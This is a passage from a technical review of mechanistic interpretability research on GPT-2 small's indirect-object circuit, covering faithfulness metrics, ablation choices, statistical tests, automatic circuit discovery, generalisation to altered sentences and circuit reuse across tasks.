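The percentage also depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both have a mean of 2.5, so the ratio of the means is 100%. The ratios for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, and their mean is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the means. The mean of the ratios is substantially higher for the real circuit too.

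Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong by 1 on both prompts. The average absolute error would show this, and in this example it is 40% of the model's mean score.

Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across the actual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably mean little, because the percentage becomes huge when the model barely prefers one name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The range of the middle half is more worrying because it describes ordinary prompts. The circuit overshoots or undershoots the model on many individual sentences, but it matches the model on average because some of these errors cancel out. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

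The circuit is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small completes each of these sentences. If its score varies this much from sentence to sentence, it is missing something that makes the model respond differently to particular names or templates, even if the omission barely affects the mean score.

### How the ablation changes the task

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so it is hard to say which ablation is right for it. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". In this model, an edge from the input to an attention head carries information the head needs about token positions.

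The edge carries position information, which is the same at a given position in every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing that the model uses, and the edge is left out of the circuit. If the value is set to zero instead, the position information is lost and the model breaks, so the edge has to be included. The correct circuit depends on the ablation method, even when the model, the prompts and the correct outputs stay the same.

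Conmy and colleagues (2023) used this model to test three automatic search methods, including their own, ACDC. They treated the circuit for zero ablation as the ground truth, but the searches used resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the ground truth and adapted all three methods to work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

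They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. With zero ablation, the indirect-object circuit would also have to work out that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation already provides that information. Both versions of the task are reasonable to study, but a circuit's score on one does not measure its faithfulness on the other.

This argument is convincing for the choice of value, but it doesn't justify all of the variation. Using a larger reference set hardly changes what the circuit has to do, and the order of averaging doesn't change it at all. In some cases one option is better. Miller and colleagues say, for example, that researchers who define a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges. The 87% is a correct measurement, but it depends on a particular combination of choices, and the combination closest to the original claim gives a worse match.

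### Statistical tests of the circuit

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests. They ablated edges by inserting values from a similar prompt. For the indirect-object task, that prompt has three unrelated names.

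- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. If the circuit and the model are equally good, each should score higher on about half of the prompts. With Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's on one prompt, the requirement is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1.
- Independence tests whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. After removing the circuit, the experimenters check whether the remainder's scores still depend on the intact model's scores from prompt to prompt. They compare the result with what they get after shuffling the scores.
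- Minimality tests for unnecessary edges. The experimenters add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges and record the change in the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much a presumably useless edge matters. A real edge should matter more than 90% of these.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model |
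|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not applicable |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring completion, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |

(For the docstring circuit, the main text reports a pass on minimality, while the appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges matter significantly.)

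The indirect-object circuit fails all three tests, although it comes closest of the four circuits to matching the model on equivalence. The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that fell short of the model by 0.01 on every prompt would fail as badly as possible, while one that was far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The independence test is easier to pass with fewer prompts, because a circuit passes if the experimenters find no dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

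Wang and colleagues' circuit passed their own minimality check, but that check differed from the one Shi and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues tested heads, could remove other heads first, and set a threshold of only 1%. Shi and colleagues tested edges with the rest of the circuit in place. They could remove about 20% of the edges with little effect on faithfulness, compared with about 50% for the circuit that chooses a later year. Some of the 20% may be edges to and from the backup name movers, which matter mainly when the name movers are missing, so a removable edge can still be part of the mechanism.

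The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit sometimes rose as Shi and colleagues removed more edges. They attribute this to complications such as the negative name movers.

They also ran easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. This rules out luck, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random subgraph that lacks a tenth of the edges will usually lack something essential.

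Removing the circuit also did significantly more damage than removing a random subgraph of the same size. It even did more damage than removing the whole model. With everything replaced by values from a sentence about other people, the model should have little preference between "Mary" and "John". Removing only the circuit moved the output even further from the model's normal behaviour, so the remainder presumably preferred "John". This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. The same caution applies to the complement test of Marks and colleagues, where the ideal score is 0 and a remainder that prefers the wrong answer scores below 0.

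### Searching for the circuit automatically

ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time and deleting each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, as in attribution patching. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which edge attribution patching also outperformed ACDC.

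Developers of these methods have often judged them by how well they recover circuits that people had traced by hand, including the indirect-object circuit. This treats the published circuit as the correct answer, but the results above show that it depends on a particular ablation, which the search may not use, and that it contains edges that a search for a small, faithful circuit should leave out. The circuit also failed the hardest version of Wang and colleagues' own completeness test.

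High overlap with the published circuit is still reassuring, because it means two different procedures found the same parts. Low overlap is harder to interpret, because the search may have failed, used a different ablation, or found something Wang and colleagues missed.

Another limitation of these searches is that they usually ignore token positions. An edge is either in the circuit everywhere or not in it at all, whereas the hand-traced circuit uses each head at one position. Haklay and colleagues identify two resulting errors:

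- Effects can cancel. An edge that contributes 3 at the second "John" and −3 at the final "to" has a total of 0, so the search discards it.
- Small effects can add up. An edge that contributes 0.3 at each of 15 positions has a total of 4.5 and outranks an edge that contributes 4 at the one position where it matters.

To measure the effect of each error, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges by importance on the indirect-object task with and without the error, then compared the top 1%. Cancellation changed 17.1% of those edges, and the adding up of small effects changed 17.5%. Using different subsets of the data changed less than 4%. About a sixth of the top-ranked edges therefore depend on how the search treats positions.

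Their solution is to score every edge separately at each position. They score the links that attention creates between positions by patching a head's query at the current position and its keys and values at earlier ones. To handle sentences of different lengths, they divide each sentence into spans that play the same role across sentences, either by hand or with a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, the resulting circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits found without distinguishing positions. The automatic divisions worked about as well as the human ones in GPT-2 small and slightly better in Llama.

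Faithfulness here means the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same top token. This avoids the problems with ratios, but it does not measure how strongly the circuit favours the name. The experiment also excludes prompts that the model gets wrong. It supports Wang and colleagues' decision to describe the circuit position by position, but does not test whether they chose the right heads.

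### How many edges the circuit needs

A search that ranks edges can produce a circuit of any size, so researchers have to decide how faithful the circuit must be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much the results depend on this decision. The study trained GPT-2 small on another billion tokens, either in the ordinary way or adversarially. In adversarial training, the model also has to predict text while an algorithm disturbs its token vectors in the most harmful direction it can find. Both versions still chose the right name more than 99% of the time.

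The model has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Elimadi ranked them with a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, then kept more and more of the top edges until the circuit reached each target:

| Faithfulness target | Ordinary training | Share of all edges | Ordinary training, other corpus | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
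| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12.3% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49.2% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Going by the first column of edge counts, the task seems to use a small part of the model when the target is 85% and about half of it when the target is 95%. These numbers are rough, because Elimadi tried only certain sizes and the true threshold lies between a reported size and the next smaller one. A better ranking might reach the same targets with fewer edges. But the steep rise at the end suggests that the last part of the behaviour is made up of many weak contributions, which a short list of heads will always leave out.

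These percentages are not on the same scale as the original 87%. Elimadi replaced ablated edges with their values from a sentence in which the two names are swapped, so that "John" is the right answer. A fully ablated model therefore doesn't lose its preference for "Mary" but prefers "John" instead. If it does so equally strongly, then 0% on this scale is a complete reversal and 50% is no preference at all. A circuit that recovers a share r of the original logit difference gets

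faithfulness = (r + 1) / 2

A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference would score 93.5%, between the last two rows of the table. A circuit that just reaches the 85% target recovers only 70% of the logit difference.

The adversarially trained model needs only 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness, although it started from the same weights and does the task about as well. All four adversarial models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks needed fewer edges at both 90% and 95%. Circuit size therefore depends on the model's particular weights as well as on the task and the faithfulness target.

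### One circuit or many

Even with the ablation and the target fixed, more than one circuit may fit the data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applied this idea to interpretability and found that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. It also found that alignments of the kind DAS looks for are not unique, since several algorithms can match one network perfectly and several subspaces can match one algorithm.

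In a toy model with two identical routes, either route alone is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness can't single out one circuit. Requiring completeness as well rules out either route alone. In GPT-2 small, this extra requirement doesn't decide between the naive circuit of 13 heads and the full circuit of 26, because neither fully passed the completeness test.

A separate problem is variance, which means that the same search can give different results on different samples of sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that finding a circuit should count as statistical estimation. If S(e, x, x′) is the effect on prompt x of replacing the value of edge e with its value from prompt x′, the search is really trying to estimate

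μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

which is the average over all the prompts the researcher cares about. In practice, the researcher has a few hundred prompts and keeps the edges whose average in that sample exceeds some threshold.

They computed S exactly for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual indirect-object prompts, and found that an edge's effect varies widely from prompt to prompt. This makes an average hard to interpret. For example, an edge that contributes 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the others has an average of 0.5, which doesn't match its effect on any prompt. The variation also makes the circuit unstable, because an edge whose average is close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes slightly.

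Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 1,000 edges share 800, the index is 800 / 1,200, or 0.67. They drew 100 new samples from the same data, reworded prompts and changed the search settings, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on tasks that included agreement and indirect objects. They report that small changes can produce very different circuits, and that fast gradient methods introduce additional noise. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and publish a circuit's stability along with its faithfulness.

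Some of this instability comes from the search method rather than the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a method whose circuits overlap across samples at least as much as those found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Its circuits are also comparably faithful, so the overlap isn't due to selecting stable but irrelevant edges. The experiments covered indirect objects, agreement and choosing a later year, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models.

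That study also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it ran a separate search for each template. If this holds for the 15 templates Wang and colleagues used, their circuit is a blend of several related ones. A blend could match the average well and still be wrong about individual sentences, which is the pattern Miller and colleagues observed.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about tasks in general. Circuits from variants of one task can share few edges, and a circuit from one variant can be unfaithful on another. The paper proposes first grouping examples by how the model processes them, then searching for one circuit per group. The groups are only hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, so researchers still have to test them.

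These results are mostly about edges and cast little doubt on the main heads. Several methods with different weaknesses have found name movers 9.6 and 9.9, for example. GPT-2 small probably has a stable core for this task, surrounded by many weaker connections. Whether those connections count as part of the circuit depends on the sentences and the threshold, so a published list of edges makes the circuit's boundary look sharper than it is.

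### A circuit that language models can recite

The indirect-object circuit has also become a test for AI agents that do interpretability research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it 20 prompts and a list of the heads in a circuit. The agent had to work out what each head does by looking at attention patterns, patching activations and converting intermediate values into logits, and it could write new prompts to test its ideas. GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

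The agent appeared competitive with human researchers on six circuits from earlier papers. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass, did about as well.

The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. The name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads it listed exactly match those in the published circuit. It made two mistakes with the duplicate-token heads, adding 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, and 2.2, which is a previous-token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

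This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave imperfect explanations even though it could recite the answers. On other tasks, where it showed no sign of having memorised the findings, it could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with a scrambled version of themselves:

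(1 − α) · original result + α · scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. An agent that only recited the paper would have been unaffected, so memory can't be the whole explanation, though it may still have played a part. An agent that remembers the published classes only needs enough evidence to match each head to one of them, which is much easier than discovering the classes. It would also cope with moderate noise and fail when the results became unreadable.

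The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head in a circuit for the same task in Pythia-160M, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A judge that compares the agent's explanation with the published label would give the agent a lower score for reporting this mismatch.

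They propose a measure that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model. For each pair of heads, they swap the matrices that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the matrices that determine what the heads copy. After each swap, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They use these distances to compute a score between −1 and 1, which is high if heads are closer to others in their own class than to heads in other classes.

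For the indirect-object circuit, they used 18 heads in six classes, apparently the original 26 without the eight backup name movers. The published classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings and an average of 0.03 for the agent's groupings. This is modest but independent support for how Wang and colleagues grouped the heads. The score doesn't depend on how the groups are labelled, so it isn't evidence that Wang and colleagues described them correctly.

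## The indirect-object circuit on altered sentences

Nearly all the scores so far come from sentences much like the ones Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit. A description of how a model does a task should also hold for slightly different sentences that pose the same task. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on sentences that repeat both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the model and the circuit on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

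### Repeating the right answer

The base prompts are sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". DoubleIO prompts add a second mention of the indirect object before the last clause, such as "Mary was happy", and TripleIO prompts add a third, such as "Mary sat on a bench". The correct next word is "Mary" in every case.

On DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, as in Wang and colleagues' own test, the three-step recipe deletes both names and leaves nothing to output. Nainani and colleagues also consider a rule that suppresses whichever name occurs most often. On TripleIO prompts that would be "Mary", and the model would answer "John". (The paper mistakenly calls the subject the most frequent name, but its prediction is right.)

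They measured mean logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's score divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention but survives on average, which neither rule predicts. Nainani and colleagues report that the model picks "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. That figure seems to be a conversion of the average logit difference rather than a count of prompts, since a difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues counted similar sentences and found the right name ahead in 76.6% of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an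 accuracy of 68.4% on another 500 altered sentences, compared with about 99% on standard ones. Two larger models in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, got at least 99.8% of the altered sentences right.

The circuit hardly gets worse on the altered sentences, so it no longer reproduces the model's mistakes. On TripleIO prompts, its preference for "Mary" is more than two and a half times as strong as the model's.

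### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this mismatch to the ablation. Take the DoubleIO sentence "When John and Mary went to the park, Mary was tired. John gave a book to". In the full model:

1. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token and induction heads register that the name has occurred before. They do the same at the second "John".
2. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect these signals. One of them, 8.6, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".
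3. The name movers therefore receive signals against both names, which weakens their preference for "Mary".

The isolated circuit processes the same sentence differently:

1. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to the circuit only at the second "John". The experimenters replace their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which removes the signal that "Mary" has recurred.
2. Head 8.6 now attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary".
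3. The name movers receive a signal mainly against "John", so they copy "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after S2, the second occurrence of the subject. The ablation removes the repetition that could mislead the circuit and keeps the one that helps it. Only "John" recurs in the base prompts, so a test on those prompts can't reveal the problem. Researchers already knew that the choice of ablation changes the circuit's score. Here the same ablation is reasonable on the base prompts but reveals the answer on the altered ones.

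The evidence comes from attention patterns on 50 prompts. In the full model, heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6 attend about equally to the positions that help and those that hurt, but in the circuit they attend clearly more to the helpful ones. Nainani and colleagues describe a cascade from duplicate-token head 3.0 through the two induction heads to 8.6. The change in 8.6 matters most, because the circuit discards the earlier heads' output at the second "Mary", wherever those heads attend. The link from 3.0 to the induction heads is less certain because it would have to go through the induction heads' queries, and Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched the routes into those queries on the original sentences.

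Even in the full model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the correct position, the second "John", and 8.10 also shows some preference for it. These heads may be why GPT-2 small still gets most DoubleIO prompts right.

### Rebuilding the circuit

To find out what the full model does on the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues started with the published circuit and restored some of the routes that the ablation had cut. These routes run from other words into the duplicate-token heads and the previous-token heads.

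On DoubleIO prompts, adding the routes from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, for a faithfulness of 0.77. Adding routes from the first "Mary" made little difference, and adding routes from other words made the circuit match the model less closely. On TripleIO prompts, the best circuit also included routes from the third "Mary" and reached a faithfulness of 0.79. Without the added routes, the circuit's logit difference was larger than the model's on both prompt types; with them, it is more than a fifth smaller.

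The researchers count 110 edges in the original circuit, 120 in the DoubleIO circuit and 130 in the TripleIO circuit. The original circuit's edge overlap is therefore 92% (110/120) with the DoubleIO circuit and 85% (110/130) with the TripleIO circuit. All three circuits contain the same 26 heads, so the node overlap is 100%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A search that starts from the old circuit and only adds to it always keeps every old edge, and Nainani and colleagues don't report testing whether the new prompts need all 110 edges. The 100% figure also depends on what counts as a node. If each head counts separately at each position, as in Wang and colleagues' 1.1% figure, a duplicate-token head at the second "Mary" is a new node.

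Repeating the path patching on the new prompts gives better evidence that the model reuses its heads. The same name movers had the largest direct effects on the output, the same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries, and no new head stood out. The earlier heads also reappeared, and their effect at the second "Mary" had the opposite sign, as expected if they now help suppress the right answer.

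### A general circuit or a wrong algorithm

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the model reuses all of its components and mechanisms and only adds inputs. This is a fair claim about the heads, but the published circuit, with its heads at fixed positions, does not generalise, since its faithfulness on TripleIO prompts is 2.59.

The same results also suggest that the description of the algorithm was wrong, or at least incomplete. A graded process, in which each repetition of a name counts against it, fits the data better than outright deletion. The first extra "Mary" lowers the model's logit difference by 1.37 and the second by another 0.89. When Wang and colleagues added an extra "John" instead, the difference rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64.

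Even if the process is graded, it is still unclear why the repeated "John" usually has more effect than the repeated "Mary". As in Wang and colleagues' sentences, the second "John" is both the latest repetition and the subject of "gave", so heads 7.3 and 7.9 could be responding to either property. These properties would be separated in a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the park, John, who had argued with Mary, gave a book to", where "Mary" is the latest repetition but "John" is still the subject. Nainani and colleagues didn't test such sentences.

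Nainani and colleagues looked for an explanation in the order of the names instead. On DoubleIO prompts, both the model and the rebuilt circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John" in the first clause. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, so they propose that the model selects between the two repeated names at this head. But this seems to predict the opposite effect. If head 2.2 attends more to "Mary", the induction heads should get a stronger signal that "Mary" has recurred, and the model should suppress that name more and do worse.

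*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* reports weaker generalisation. It ran a separate automatic search on each of several variants of the task, then tested each circuit on another variant. The changes included adding a third name, inserting a sentence, using a passive verb, replacing names with letters and changing the order of the names. In six of the seven pairs of variants compared in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. In the seventh, neither did.

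Unlike the work of Nainani and colleagues, the study didn't begin with an existing circuit, so its searches could drop edges. Some of the failures may come from the faithfulness ratios, which are less reliable when the model is often wrong. GPT-2 small is right only 61% of the time with a third name and 68% with an inserted sentence. Low accuracy can't explain the result for name order, because GPT-2 small gets about 99% of the prompts right in either order. No pair transferred both ways, so even this small change made at least one of the two circuits fail.

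### Changing only the order of the names

Ge and colleagues described different mechanisms for the two orders but examined only one sentence in each. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model got right.

When a head attends strongly to some position, their method splits the attention score into contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction of the head's W_QK matrix. It then recomputes the attention weight, leaving out the largest contributions one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the omitted contributions as the cause and repeats the process for the heads that supplied them, working backwards through the model. The method requires neither a second sentence nor ablation of the model.

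The researchers compared the resulting circuits by the share of edges and directions they had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names. The 15 sentence templates produced no clear subgroups. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording instead of name order.

Many of the signals in GPT-2 small are the same for both name orders, but name mover 9.9 receives very different ones. When "Mary" comes second, several heads mark the name with a signal that Franco and colleagues label as the second item in a parallel pair, and 9.9 attends to the marked name. When "Mary" comes first, it can't be the second item, so 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about sentence structure.

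This agrees well with Ge and colleagues' idea that the model looks for "the name after *and*", although the two studies used quite different methods. The split into two groups rests on many prompts, but the detailed comparison uses one representative circuit from each group. A language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their labels fit better than chance. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. Still, GPT-2 small apparently handles the two orders differently, unlike the three-step recipe.

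### An audit of failures

The altered sentences above were designed to challenge the circuit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, instead looked for failures on ordinary prompts and asked which sparse features accompany them. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small continued each prompt with its most probable tokens, and a prompt counted as a success only if the first word of the continuation was exactly the right name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts (79.7%) and failed on 61.

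The researchers passed the residual stream entering layer 8 through a public SAE with 24,576 features and averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. They then compared failures with successes using Cohen's d:

d = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / pooled standard deviation

After correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly. Feature 17,491 differed most (d = 2.93), with a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its public label, which a language model wrote, is about cryptographic keys.

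GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that contained "the keys", one of the eight objects, compared with 19 of the other 255. The template hardly mattered, as accuracy on each one was within four percentage points of the overall accuracy.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the word "keys" activates the cryptography feature, which then disrupts the circuit. They tested this idea with three controls:

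- Removing the feature from every position in the 45 prompts didn't help. The number of successes fell from three to two.
- A classifier that predicted failures from the raw residual stream did as well as one that used the 100 most discriminating features. The classifiers' scores, measured by the chance that a random failure ranks above a random success, were 0.929 and 0.927.
- With five different random seeds for generating prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 came first only with the original seed.

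They concluded that the effect of "the keys" is real and that the feature doesn't explain it. Feature 17,491 alone scores 0.839 as a predictor, and a rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would score 0.84, so the feature seems only to detect the word "keys". The features that came first with the other seeds were also among the top five in the original run, and they probably detect the word too, since "keys" falls within the last three tokens of "gave the keys to".

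On the prompts without "the keys", only five features still differed significantly, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no clear pattern. The audit covers one SAE at one layer, and that layer is a poor place to look for a failure of the circuit because the residual stream entering layer 8 hasn't yet passed through two of the four S-inhibition heads or any of the name movers.

### Two meanings of accuracy

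The audit's accuracy of 79.7% and the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if "Mary" scored higher than "John". The audit required "Mary" to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. If the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%, it is correct only by Wang and colleagues' standard.

Such cases should be fairly common, because the right name had an average probability of only 49% in the original study. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their accuracy is within the range reported by Wang and colleagues, but the original paper gives no such figure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which compares only the right and wrong continuations, describes GPT-2 small as nearly perfect on the task.

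This difference may also explain the failures on the 45 prompts about keys. "John gave the keys to" can easily continue with "the car" or "the house", so GPT-2 small may have written "the" while still ranking "Mary" far above "John". The audit doesn't report what the model wrote, but the logit difference between the names on those prompts would show whether the circuit failed. If that logit difference is normal, the indirect-object circuit worked, and the model failed to predict that a name comes next, which the circuit was never meant to explain.

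## Reuse of circuits across tasks, constructions and languages

GPT-2 small still relies mostly on the same attention heads for altered indirect-object sentences. Researchers have also asked whether a model uses the same components for different tasks, or for one task in different languages. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if every task has its own circuit, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

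"Reuse" can mean three things:

- Shared parts: the same heads, neurons or features matter in both settings.
- Shared roles: the components that matter do the same job in both settings, such as copying a name.
- Transfer: a circuit or intervention that researchers derived in one setting works in the other.

None of these guarantees the others. The same head can do different things in two circuits. Two separately trained models have no parts in common, but both may contain heads that copy names. Among the earlier results, the 85% overlap between the circuits for agreement across relative clauses and across prepositional phrases is an example of shared parts. The English agreement direction that changes Spanish verbs and the filler-gap directions that work across constructions are examples of transfer.

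### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with a task that involves naming an object's colour. The colour prompt lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red pen and a black ball, and ends with a question about the cup's colour. A solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 small does badly at the colour task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each.

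The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium has the same classes of heads as the one in GPT-2 small. The main difference is in the negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has only one, head 19.1, and it attends to the repeated subject and makes that name less likely instead. This head has the largest direct effect of any head in the model.

For the colour question, path patching revealed these steps:

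1. Duplicate-token and induction heads register at the second "cup" that the word has occurred before.
2. At the last token, "content gatherer" heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) collect information about which object the question concerns.
3. Name movers, which here copy colours, attend to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most.

Blocking the content gatherer heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way had no effect.

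The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Only the indirect-object circuit uses the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1, and only the colour circuit uses the content gatherers. The shared heads do the same jobs in both tasks. In both, a repeated word guides the mover heads' attention, towards a position in the colour task and away from one in the indirect-object task.

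For comparison, the indirect-object circuit contains only 3 of the 18 components that GPT-2 medium uses to choose a later year, and 4 of the 16 it uses to name a country's capital. But at least half of the components for each task are MLPs, which the comparison between names and colours left out. Among heads alone, the circuit contains 3 of the 9 for years and 4 of the 7 for capitals. The four shared heads for capitals are movers, which retrieve the capital from the position of the country's name.

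Copying an answer to the last position therefore seems to be a common final step, even in otherwise dissimilar tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its comparison of two yes/no tasks, where shared heads might reflect how the model produces an answer rather than how it weighs the evidence.

### Repairing the colour task

GPT-2 medium always output one of the three colours, but it was right only about half the time. The S-inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all three colours, so they didn't direct the mover heads to the correct one.

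Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 gave 78.1%.

The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong, so the model couldn't have made this repair by itself. The gain from head 19.1 is also unsurprising, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition heads provide better evidence that a real mechanism transfers between tasks. After the change to these heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and about the same or more to the right one, as expected from the indirect-object circuit, even though the experimenters hadn't altered the movers. The connection between S-inhibition heads and movers therefore works for colours as well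 as names, but GPT-2 medium does not normally make good use of it in the colour task. The content gatherers are in roughly the same layers as the S-inhibition heads, and Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about the object arrives too late for the S-inhibition heads to use.

They also looked briefly at two larger models, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten indirect-object heads behaved as movers in both tasks and one as a negative mover. The tasks in that model therefore use heads in the same roles, but their most important heads differ, perhaps because a larger model has more heads that can do the same job.

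### Running one task's circuit on another

Comparing lists of heads can also suggest more reuse than there is. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested this in GPT-2 small on nine tasks, including indirect objects and subject-verb agreement. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then compared the overlap of each pair of circuits (the Jaccard index) with each circuit's faithfulness on the other's task.

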